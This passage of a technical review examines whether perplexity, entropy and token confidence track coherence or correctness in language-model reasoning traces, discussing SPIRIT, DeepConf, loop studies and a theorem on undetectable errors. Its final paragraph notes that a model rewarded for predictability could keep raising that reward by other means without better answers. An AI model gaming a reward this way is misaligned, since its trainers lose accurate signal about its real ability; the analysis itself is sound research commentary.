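Researchers seem to have made little use of this connection. The survey's overview of published methods lists measures of token uncertainty as tests of groundedness (whether a step agrees with the question) and utility (whether it helps reach the right answer), but not of coherence.

### Removing steps and measuring the change

SPIRIT, the source of the word problem, uses perplexity to find unnecessary steps in a trace. Its developers first checked whether perplexity and accuracy change together when steps are removed. They wrote worked examples by hand for three kinds of problem and put them in the prompt for the model to imitate. Then they deleted randomly chosen steps from all the examples at once, had the model solve new problems, and recorded its accuracy and the perplexity of its output. They computed all the perplexities with Llama-3-8B, including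 those they compared with GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

| Task | Correlation with Llama-3-8B's accuracy | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | −0.690 | −0.860 |
| Derivatives | −0.997 | −0.993 |
| Time differences | −0.850 | −0.973 |

These correlations are strong but rest on very few data points. The paper doesn't include the number, though the published p-values imply about ten for linear equations and seven for time differences. The perplexity is also measured on the model's new output, not on the step that follows a gap. Poor examples may confuse the model, which would make its output both less certain and less accurate without any change in coherence.

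SPIRIT calls a step critical if removing it raises perplexity significantly. To prune examples in a prompt, it tries deleting each step in turn, has the model answer a few dozen calibration questions, and averages the perplexity of the model's output. The step whose deletion gives the lowest average is the least important, so it is removed first.

For training data there is no new output to score, so SPIRIT computes the perplexity of the trace itself. If PPL<sub>0</sub> is the perplexity of the original trace and PPL<sub>−k</sub> is its perplexity without step *k*, two thresholds *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> decide what happens to the least important step:

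- If PPL<sub>−k</sub> is below *t*<sub>1</sub> × PPL<sub>0</sub>, the program deletes the step.
- If PPL<sub>−k</sub> is above *t*<sub>2</sub> × PPL<sub>0</sub>, the program stops and keeps the remaining steps.
- In between, a language model merges the step with a neighbour, and the program keeps the merged version if its perplexity is lower than with plain deletion.

In the classroom problem, merging gives "(40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27", which saves a line but still explains the 36.

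Deleting steps with SPIRIT works better than deleting them at random. Cutting the worked examples for linear equations from seven steps to four lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 82.0% to 72.6% with SPIRIT's choice of steps and to 57.0% with a random choice. Merging steps didn't help on that task, but on the harder task of converting numbers between bases, with 6 of 12 steps left, it gave higher accuracy than plain deletion for all five models, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. That fits the idea that unexplained numbers do harm, although the experiment measured accuracy and not the coherence of the examples.

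The rule for training data has a weakness as a test of coherence, because deleting a step also removes that step's own surprisal from the average. Suppose a trace has four steps of ten tokens each, and the third step, which contains the one real idea, has a mean NLL of 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the others. The perplexity of the whole trace is 1.49. If deleting the third step leaves an unexplained number in the fourth that adds 2.2 to the total NLL, as in the classroom example, perplexity falls to 1.31. The deleted step therefore looks less important than one whose removal leaves the average unchanged.

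It would be cleaner to score only the text after the gap, with and without step *k* as context:

$$G_k = \ln s(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k}) - \ln s(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here *s* is the scorer, *x* is the question and *y*<sub>&gt;k</sub> is everything after step *k*. In the example *G<sub>k</sub>* is 2.2, which correctly indicates that the later text needed the missing step. A stock phrase would have a *G<sub>k</sub>* close to zero. (A step that merely announces the next one, such as "Now we divide", would score above zero, so the measure isn't perfect either.)

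In the fine-tuning experiments, two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, learned more from traces that SPIRIT had shortened using Llama-3-8B's perplexities than from traces shortened using their own. The researchers suggest that a weaker model's perplexity also reflects other things, such as how natural the language is and how well the model handles mathematical notation. If so, high perplexity at a step under a weak model may have little to do with whether something is missing.

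### Peaks at "wait" and "but"

A moving average of perplexity can locate a gap in a trace, which a single figure for the whole trace can't do. In the appendix to *OPERA*, Jiang and colleagues compute perplexity over a sliding window of 25 tokens in their training traces. The median stays low and stable for most of the trace, and they mark peaks at words such as "wait" and "but". These peaks are dense in the first 2,500 tokens and isolated later, for instance around tokens 10,000 and 13,000. They read the isolated peaks as points where the model detected a possible error in its reasoning and tried to correct it.

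The link between peaks and these words comes partly from how Jiang and colleagues define a peak. They mark one only if the local perplexity is well above the median and the token is on their list of reflective words. They don't mark an unexpected number or an unexplained claim, however high its perplexity. They also report no labelled errors, so we can't tell how many of the marked points followed a real mistake.

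Even a genuine peak doesn't indicate whether a turn in the reasoning helped, because "wait" can be improbable under the scoring model both when it needlessly interrupts correct work and when it follows an error and may save the solution. On the whole, these turns seem to do more good than harm. Removing reflective words from the training traces lowered Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench from 76.6 to 71.7. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, also note that words such as "but", "alternatively" and "wait" may be more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, contrary to their intuition. Selecting traces without peaks might therefore discard those in which the model corrected itself.

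*OPERA* contains a better test of whether a change of direction was useful, in the reward that Jiang and colleagues use for further training. A reflective step earns credit only if a reference answer becomes more probable after it:

$$\ln p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, s_{1:j}) > \ln p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, s_{1:j-1})$$

where *s*<sub>1:j</sub> are the steps up to and including the reflective one. This looks at what the step achieves and ignores how surprising its wording is. But, like the measure in *NOVER*, it requires a reference answer.

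### Repetition and loops

Repetitive text provides the clearest evidence against reading low perplexity as coherence. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with fluency in texts of up to 100 tokens. The texts came from models steered towards a topic such as carrots, in some cases by altering their internal activations. A large language model rated the fluency of each text, in reasonable agreement with human raters, and a different model computed the perplexity.

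Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Some of the published examples explain why.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a young rabbit that dreamed of the sun | 17.47 |
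| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The nonsense has the lowest perplexity and a grammatical question has the highest. A much cruder measure, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. These are short texts from models the researchers had interfered with, so the figures don't carry over directly to chains of thought. Macocco and colleagues trace the underlying problem to earlier work, including *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman and colleagues, first released in 2019, which found that maximising likelihood leads to predictable and repetitive text.

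Reasoning models produce this kind of text without interference. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), they often repeat the same passage endlessly in their chain of thought. All the models in that study looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and models trained to imitate a stronger model looped far more than that model did. Most models also looped more on harder AIME problems.

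*Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of statements. Numerical loops were equally common in all types of model, but statement loops were significantly more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned models. Loops generally began when the reasoning had reached an impasse.

The longer a loop lasts, the more it lowers perplexity, because the model becomes more confident with each repetition. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens of ordinary reasoning with a mean NLL of 0.40, gets stuck, and repeats itself for 700 tokens with a mean NLL of 0.01. Perplexity falls from 1.49 when the model gets stuck to 1.14 at the end. If hard problems cause more loops, a model could have its lowest perplexities on the problems it handles worst.

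Loops are easy to detect by counting repeated passages. The share of distinct words also works for texts of similar length, but it falls as any text gets longer, so using it to compare a 500-token trace with a 10,000-token trace would be misleading.

### How evenly surprise is spread

Perplexity averages surprisal over a trace and ignores where it falls. Linguists have a hypothesis about where it ought to fall. Uniform information density holds that speakers spread information as evenly as they can, so that no part of an utterance overloads the listener. One formal version says that the effort of processing *N* units with surprisals *s<sub>n</sub>* is proportional to

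$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^{\,\alpha} + cN, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where *c* is a constant cost per unit. Because *α* is greater than 1, a large surprisal costs more than its share. With *α* = 2, two units with surprisals of 2 and 2 cost 8 (plus the constant part), while surprisals of 1 and 3 cost 10. The perplexity is the same in both cases.

If good reasoning worked like considerate speech, entropy should be even across the steps of a coherent trace. Gwak and colleagues tested this with the average entropy of each step, rescaled so that the lowest step in a trace was 0 and the highest 1. They used the variance over all steps to measure evenness across the whole trace. To measure local smoothness, they counted abrupt jumps between neighbouring steps, defined as changes more than three standard deviations away from the trace's average change.

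They sampled five traces per problem, used each measure to select one, and checked that trace's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025.

| Trace chosen | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 40 | 33 | 67 |
| Lowest entropy | 48 | 34 | 60 |
| Fewest abrupt jumps | 53 | 39 | 69 |
| Most abrupt jumps | 27 | 36 | 63 |
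| Most uneven overall | 52 | 37 | 70 |
| Most even overall | 33 | 27 | 66 |

The best traces were smooth from one step to the next but uneven overall. In correct traces, entropy typically fluctuated at first, then settled, and finally fell towards zero as the trace approached the answer. In incorrect traces, entropy stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. A coherent solution may well follow the pattern of the correct traces, since a problem has more open questions at the beginning than at the end.

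The finding about smoothness is more reliable than the one about unevenness, which reversed on other competitions. On HMMT 2025, the Llama-based model did better with the most even traces (27%) than with the most uneven ones (18%), and Qwen3-8B showed the same reversal on a third competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to one problem. The number of jumps may also partly reflect length, because a trace with fewer steps has fewer chances to jump. The experiment measured correct answers, so its results are evidence about coherence only if correctness and coherence are correlated.

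Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, did a similar analysis on 60 GSM8K problems, using the NLL of each step. They claim that evenness predicts correct answers in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, and that the relationship reverses in models distilled from a reinforcement-learning model. Their published figures don't support a reversal. They subtract the variance of incorrect traces from that of correct ones, so a positive result means that the correct traces were less even. The result is +0.020 for a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters and +0.013 for a distilled model of the same size, so correct traces were less even in both. They interpret the first result as showing that correct traces were more even. A later table also gives +0.002 for the same fine-tuned model at the same accuracy. The study is weak evidence because it uses only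 60 problems and the differences are small.

### One wrong token

Gaps, loops and jumps all affect how a trace reads. An arithmetic error may not. Consider this question: "A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 60 pencils. How many are left?" A model writes:

> There are 14 boxes with 12 pencils each, so the school has 14 × 12 = 158 pencils. It gives away 60, so 158 − 60 = 98 pencils are left.

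The trace is coherent because the reader can see where every number comes from and the steps are in a sensible order. It is also invalid, because 14 × 12 is 168, and the answer should be 108.

Suppose the trace has 40 tokens, and the scorer gives "168" a probability of 0.95 and "158" a probability of 0.02. Suppose also that the other 39 tokens have a mean NLL of 0.30 in either version. This is reasonable even for the second calculation, since the scorer will give "158" a high probability once it has appeared in the trace. The error then adds ln(0.95/0.02), or 3.86, to the total NLL. In a trace of *N* tokens, replacing a token of probability *p* with one of probability *q* multiplies the perplexity by (*p*/*q*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>, so the effect shrinks quickly as the trace gets longer.

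| Tokens in the trace | Perplexity with "168" | Perplexity with "158" | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.341 | 1.477 | 10% |
| 400 | 1.349 | 1.362 | 1% |
| 4,000 | 1.350 | 1.351 | 0.1% |

Modern reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, and at that length the error is invisible in the average.

A local measure detects the error better. In a window of 25 tokens around it, perplexity rises from 1.34 to 1.56, which would stand out against a stable background. The procedure in *OPERA* would still miss it, because "158" isn't on the list of reflective words. A local measure also works only if the scorer gives the wrong token a low probability. When a model scores its own trace, it may have written "158" because it gave that number a high probability. At a probability of 0.6, the surprisal is 0.51, which hardly raises perplexity even in the window, so errors that a model makes consistently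 are the hardest to find this way.

### Judged coherence after reinforcement learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, asked whether RLVR improves the reasoning as well as the answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. GPT-4o translated each trace into formal logic and checked it for false premises, false rules, calculation errors and badly formatted answers. The researchers called a trace coherent if GPT-4o found none of these.

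The researchers count a trace as coherent only if its final answer is correct. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent, while the base model scored 0% by definition. The fairer comparison is on problems that both models solved, where the trained model still did better, with up to 96% of its traces coherent. However, GPT-4o was a weak judge of coherence, giving the right label to only 57.8% of the traces that people had annotated.

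Samineni and colleagues also define "coherence" differently from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey. They count calculation errors as failures of coherence, where the survey counts them as failures of validity, and they treat omitted steps as false rules. One example in their instructions to GPT-4o concerns a buyer who pays $54,000 for 3,600 acorns. The trace gives a price of $15 each without showing the division, and the instructions label this a false rule. Under the survey's definitions, the $15 step would be valid but incoherent. Samineni and colleagues' claim that validity implies coherence therefore holds for their definitions but not for the survey's, in which a valid step can lack an explanation.

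Samineni and colleagues didn't check validity, because formally verifying every step isn't practical at this scale, and they warn that a trace without visible local errors may still fall short of a sound solution. They also didn't measure perplexity. RLVR tends to lower self-scored perplexity by sharpening, so in a run like theirs perplexity would probably fall while judged coherence rose. This could happen even if neither affected the other.

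## Predictability and correct answers

Correctness is easier to test than coherence because a program can usually check a final answer without a judge. Researchers have therefore tested many times whether a model's more predictable traces are more often right, usually calling predictability "confidence". On average they are, but the advantage is often small, and in one careful study trace length explains all of it.

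### Comparing traces for the same problem

A model tends to write predictable traces for easy problems, and it also tends to get those problems right. Predictability and correctness will therefore be correlated across problems, even if good traces are no more predictable than bad ones for the same problem.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Suppose it writes 100 traces for each kind of question, with a perplexity of 1.2 for every easy question and 1.6 for every hard one. If we draw one correct and one wrong trace at random from all 200, the correct one has the lower perplexity about 90% of the time, and the two are equal about 10% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.95. This is the AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups, where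 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Among traces for the same question, however, every perplexity is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score identifies easy questions almost perfectly but can't help anyone choose between two answers. The fair measure makes the comparison within each question and then averages:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P\big(s(y^{+}) > s(y^{-}) \mid q\big)$$

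Here *Q* is the set of questions with at least one correct and one wrong trace, *s* is the score, and *y*<sup>+</sup> and *y*<sup>−</sup> are a correct and a wrong trace for question *q*. Ties again count as half.

Gwak and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, was a small test of this kind. Choosing the lowest-entropy trace out of five raised accuracy on AIME 2025 for two models and lowered it for a third.

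### DeepConf

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence in favour of predictability. Its method, DeepConf, builds on majority voting, in which a model writes many traces for a problem and the most common answer is selected. DeepConf gives confident traces more weight and can exclude the others from the vote. This can only help if confidence distinguishes correct traces from incorrect ones for the same problem.

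DeepConf's measure of confidence is not perplexity. At position *i*, it uses the probabilities *P<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) of the *k* most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

A high value means high confidence, which may seem backwards for an average of surprisals. The reason is that when one token takes nearly all the probability, the others become extremely improbable and dominate the average. With *k* = 3, two invented cases look like this:

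| Probabilities of the top three tokens | Token confidence | Surprisal if the model draws the first | Surprisal if it draws the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 | 0.02 | 4.61 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Like entropy, token confidence is the same whichever token the model draws, so DeepConf's results are evidence about a close relative of perplexity.

Fu and colleagues argue that an average over the whole trace can hide a breakdown in one part. They propose several local scores based on windows of about 2,000 tokens, including the lowest average in any window and "tail confidence", the average over the last 2,048 tokens. To test these scores, they generated 4,096 traces per problem, held the vote among 512 of them at a time, and averaged the results over 64 repetitions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of their 14 combinations of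 model and benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Majority vote | All traces, weighted by average confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

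Keeping the top 10% of traces by tail confidence beat the majority vote in 11 of the 14 combinations, though sometimes by only 0.1 points, and did worse in the other three. The largest gain, on HMMT, equals about four of the 30 problems, and the increase from 97.0% to 99.9% equals about one. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong, and name confident wrong traces as a key limitation of the method.

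The middle column weights votes by the score closest to perplexity, an average over the whole trace. This changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 combinations. The average could still be informative, because weighting is a weak intervention. Suppose 300 wrong traces agree on an answer and have a confidence of 14 each, while 212 correct traces have a confidence of 16 each. Confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4,200 to 3,392. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the traces would make the correct answer win.

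DeepConf can also save computation by stopping a trace as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete traces for the same problem. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than a full majority vote and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.9%.

### Log-probability and perplexity in five bins

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* compares perplexity with other measures. The researchers tested eight model variants on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA, with 25 responses per question. For each measure, they sorted the responses into five equal bins and computed the correlation between the measure and accuracy across the bins. The table shows the average correlation over the 32 combinations of model variant and benchmark, and how often the correlation had the wrong sign.

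| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Shortness | 0.594 | 3 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 |

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The paper introduces the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the model's layers, based on provisional predictions read from the intermediate layers.

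The gap between the first two rows is strange, because perplexity always falls as the average log-probability rises. Negative perplexity and average log-probability therefore rank individual traces in the same order, so the five bins should contain the same traces and have the same accuracy under both measures. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.616 for log-probability and −0.677 for negative perplexity.

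The difference must come from the scale or from averaging within the bins. The paper uses the Pearson correlation, which depends on the distances between values as well as their order. Suppose the least predictable bin contains 99 ordinary traces, each with a mean NLL of 0.6, and one garbled trace with a mean NLL of 6. The garbled trace has a perplexity of 403, enough to distort the bin's average perplexity.

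| Bin | Accuracy | Average NLL | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least predictable | 75% | 0.65 | 5.84 |
| Second | 50% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Third | 60% | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Fourth | 70% | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Most predictable | 80% | 0.20 | 1.22 |

With these invented figures, accuracy has a correlation of 0.30 with log-probability and −0.30 with negative perplexity, even though both use the same traces and bins. A rank correlation across the bins would be the same for both measures. The published 0.219 is therefore no reason to think that log-probability identifies correct traces better than perplexity does.

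The correlations may also overstate how useful predictability is for choosing between traces. The description of the method suggests that the bins pool responses from all the questions in a benchmark. If so, the correlations partly reflect how easy the questions were.

The paper's voting experiment avoids this problem. For each question, the researchers took 48 responses, kept the half with the highest self-certainty over their first 50 tokens, and held a vote among them. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this did worse than a vote among all 48 on three of the four benchmarks, scoring 87.3% instead of 92.7% on AIME 2025. Keeping the shortest half did worse on all four. This isn't a strong test of confidence, because 50 tokens is a very short part of a trace. But it shows that a correlation of about 0.6 across bins doesn't guarantee a better choice of answer.

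### Confidence and the length of a trace

Shortness had a higher average correlation than log-probability in that study, so confidence may work partly by picking out short traces. Models often write more when they are stuck. If long traces also tend to have low confidence, confidence will predict correctness even if it adds no information beyond the token count.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this for DeepConf's lowest-window score. The study used 8,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16 for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. The within-problem AUROC can be computed only for problems with both right and wrong answers among their 16 traces, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K.

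| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking the traces from shortest to longest beat the confidence score on MATH500 and roughly tied with it on GSM8K. To remove length, Mallappa subtracted the part of each score that length predicts. For trace *j* of problem *i*, with confidence *s* and length *L*, the remainder is

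$$r_{ij} = (s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i) - \beta\,\big(\ln L_{ij} - \overline{\ln L}_i\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the traces of the same problem and *β* is one slope fitted to all the problems together. What remained was no better than chance on either benchmark. The 95% intervals run from 0.372 to 0.607 and from 0.463 to 0.575, so a modest effect is still possible, especially on MATH500.

This shows only that the score added nothing detectable beyond length. Uncertainty may still matter, since a model may write a long trace because it is uncertain, and removing the effect of length would then also remove some of the effect of uncertainty. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because length takes no extra work to measure.

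Part of the connection with length comes from taking a minimum, since a longer trace has more windows and so more chances of containing a low one. This matters because confidence drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a long window preserves that drift. If confidence only fluctuated independently from token to token, the number of windows would have little effect, because the average of 2,048 values would have a standard deviation about 45 times smaller than that of a single value. Within single MATH500 traces, Mallappa found that the lowest window fell by 0.74 as the measured portion grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the same confidence values into random order, which destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

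Perplexity averages over all tokens instead of taking a minimum, so this side effect doesn't apply to it directly. Among correct MATH500 traces, average confidence had a rank correlation of only −0.08 with length, compared with −0.50 for lowest-window confidence. But average confidence also predicted correctness no better than chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length.

Length also affects likelihood scores mechanically, as in the earlier example of irrelevant steps. An experiment in *U-Space* (2026) added filler while holding the question and answer fixed. The filler raised the total NLL and lowered the per-token average, although the answer was just as likely to be right.

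Mallappa also looked at words such as "wait", which Fu and colleagues link to disrupted reasoning and later errors. Confidence fell sharply at these words and recovered over about 50 tokens, but the dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH500. Gwak and colleagues suggested the opposite pattern, although the difference here is small.

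Mallappa acknowledges the audit's limits. It covers one small model at one temperature on two fairly easy benchmarks, where a majority vote already gets 92% and 91% of answers right. DeepConf's gains came from much larger models on harder problems with longer traces, and nobody has shown that length explains those gains. The audit is a good reason to repeat the analysis on those models and problems, with length as a baseline.

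*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length was a strong signal of correctness in eight models, with AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500, but that it transferred to other domains less well than any other signal in the study. Some of its strength may reflect difficulty, since hard problems lead to long answers. The log-probability of the whole sequence did better outside its original domain than inside it for six of the eight models. A likelihood score may therefore be more useful than length on unfamiliar tasks, even if length works better on familiar ones.

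### Confidence over the course of a trace

A single score also doesn't show when the model becomes confident. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats the uncertainty of successive tokens as a time series. It reports that the shape of this series strongly predicts correctness on math and logic problems, although correct and incorrect traces overlap.

In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) took this further by training a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace's final answer is right. Its only input is the sequence of DeepConf confidences for up to the last 2,048 tokens, without the question or the text. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa to generate 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a collection of subject exams.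 They kept all the traces for a question in the same data split, so the network couldn't do well on the test by memorising questions from training.

NeuralConf separated correct from incorrect answers better than tail confidence at every input length tested. When the network was given only 64 tokens at a time, windows near the end of the trace generally predicted correctness better than earlier ones. This makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about reasoning, because the end of a trace usually restates the answer. Late confidence may mostly reflect the model's certainty about that answer.

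These results don't contradict Mallappa's, because Liu and colleagues did not control for length. For traces shorter than 2,048 tokens, the network could in principle infer the length from the amount of padding. A 64-token window doesn't reveal the total length so directly, which suggests that the signal contains more than length. But the AUC they report does not appear to compare traces within each question, so the network could also raise it by detecting the confidence pattern of an easy question.

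Voting again provides the within-problem test, and the improvement was small.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Weighted by NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

Each benchmark had 300 test questions, so NeuralConf's gains amount to about two more correct answers on GSM8K and MMLU and one on MATH. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence, which had worked well on HMMT for a larger model, reduced accuracy on all three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues point out that 10% of 128 traces provides far fewer votes than 10% of 512.

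### Confident traces with right answers and poor reasoning

Selecting traces by confidence may not yield good reasoning, even where it yields correct answers. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 traces per problem from nine models on six benchmarks. They ranked the traces by the average probability of their least likely tokens and had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of the most confident ones. The grades cover logical flow, internal consistency, usefulness of the steps and agreement with the question, and combine into a score from 0 to 100.

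For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average grade rose from 85.7 for the more confident half of its traces to 88.5 for the most confident 10%. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the average grade fell from 81.5 to 69.7, although accuracy rose slightly, from 77.1% to 79.3%. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces contained a short correct solution followed by repetitive text, which raised the confidence score and lowered the grade.

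This is the loop problem from the previous section, but here measuring accuracy doesn't reveal it because the answer is right. When Pathak and colleagues measured confidence by average log-probability instead, the ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.983), so we expect perplexity to behave similarly.

One reason for caution is that the ranking pools traces from all the problems in a benchmark, although Pathak and colleagues checked that easy problems don't dominate the top 10%. Another is that the judge is given the correct answer, which may raise its grades for traces that reach it. That bias can't explain the result for Phi-4-Reasoning, whose confident traces received low grades despite their correct answers.

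### A wrong answer that perplexity can't detect

The studies so far measure how often predictable traces are right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a wide class of models there must be wrong answers that barely raise perplexity.

Their proof concerns a simple task. The model receives a string of bits, such as 01010, and has to write it out again. The main assumptions are:

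- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. Most of the common ways of telling a transformer where each token stands satisfy this condition.
- It always writes its most probable token.
- There is some endless string of which it can copy every opening stretch, always giving the right bit a probability clearly above one half.
- It never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

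Suppose one bit is flipped in a long opening stretch of that string. An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that in such a model, changing one token among very many has a vanishingly small effect on the output probabilities. The model therefore still writes the original string, with the original bit in place of the flipped one, so its copy is wrong.

Perplexity on the correct copy nevertheless stays low, because one surprising token hardly affects an average over many tokens, as with the wrong product in the pencil problem. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99, except the flipped one, which gets 0.001. The perplexity is 1.017, compared with 1.010 for the string that the model copies correctly. As the strings get longer, the difference shrinks towards zero.

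Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. They used a small transformer trained for copying and the language model Gemma 3 4B. As expected, when the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Both models showed this trend, though the Gemma results were noisy.

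These perplexities are for the correct copy. Scoring the model's own output instead makes the problem worse. When given the altered string, the model writes the original string and assigns high probability to almost every bit, including the wrong bit, so the perplexity of its output doesn't reveal the error.

The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and copying thousands of bits isn't much like solving an algebra problem. But a chain of thought often includes numbers copied from the question or an earlier line, and one wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

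### Accuracy against confidence

Averaging over many tokens is not the only difficulty. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that makes one yes-or-no prediction per question, always with the same confidence *c* in its choice, and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

$$\ln \text{PPL} = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

One model might be right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99, and another might be right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.85.

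| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.470 | 1.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.163 + 0.15 × 1.897 = 0.423 | 1.53 |

The less accurate model has the lower perplexity. The more accurate model has a higher perplexity because it gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 on each question it got wrong. At the same confidence, it would need an accuracy of 91.0% to match the other model's perplexity.

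Perplexity is designed to penalise the first model's fault, which is that it assigns near-certainty to its answers but is wrong one time in ten. With a confidence of 0.90, the same model would have a perplexity of 1.38, much lower than the other model's. The example shows only that perplexity combines accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and success) in a single number, so it can't be used to rank models by accuracy alone.

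Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps, and compared the copies. On strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

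This trade-off applies when models are scored on known correct answers. Self-scoring does not penalise overconfidence. If the two models above sample answers at temperature 1 and score their own samples, the first has a perplexity of 1.06 and the second 1.53. The first would still have a perplexity of 1.06 if it were right only 10% of the time.

### Predictability as a training reward

If predictable traces are more often right, training a model to be more predictable might improve its reasoning without using correct answers. Several groups proposed this in 2025. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), some found that rewarding confidence alone significantly improved reasoning, while others rewarded low entropy without any labels.

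A simplified example shows why rewarding a model for predictable text could raise its accuracy at first. Suppose that on 70 of 100 problems, the model's most likely answer is correct and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its most likely answer is wrong and it gives the correct one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 70%. Accuracy can't rise further this way, and the model has lost its 20% chance of solving each of the other 30 problems. But the reward can continue to rise if the model finds other ways to make its text predictable.

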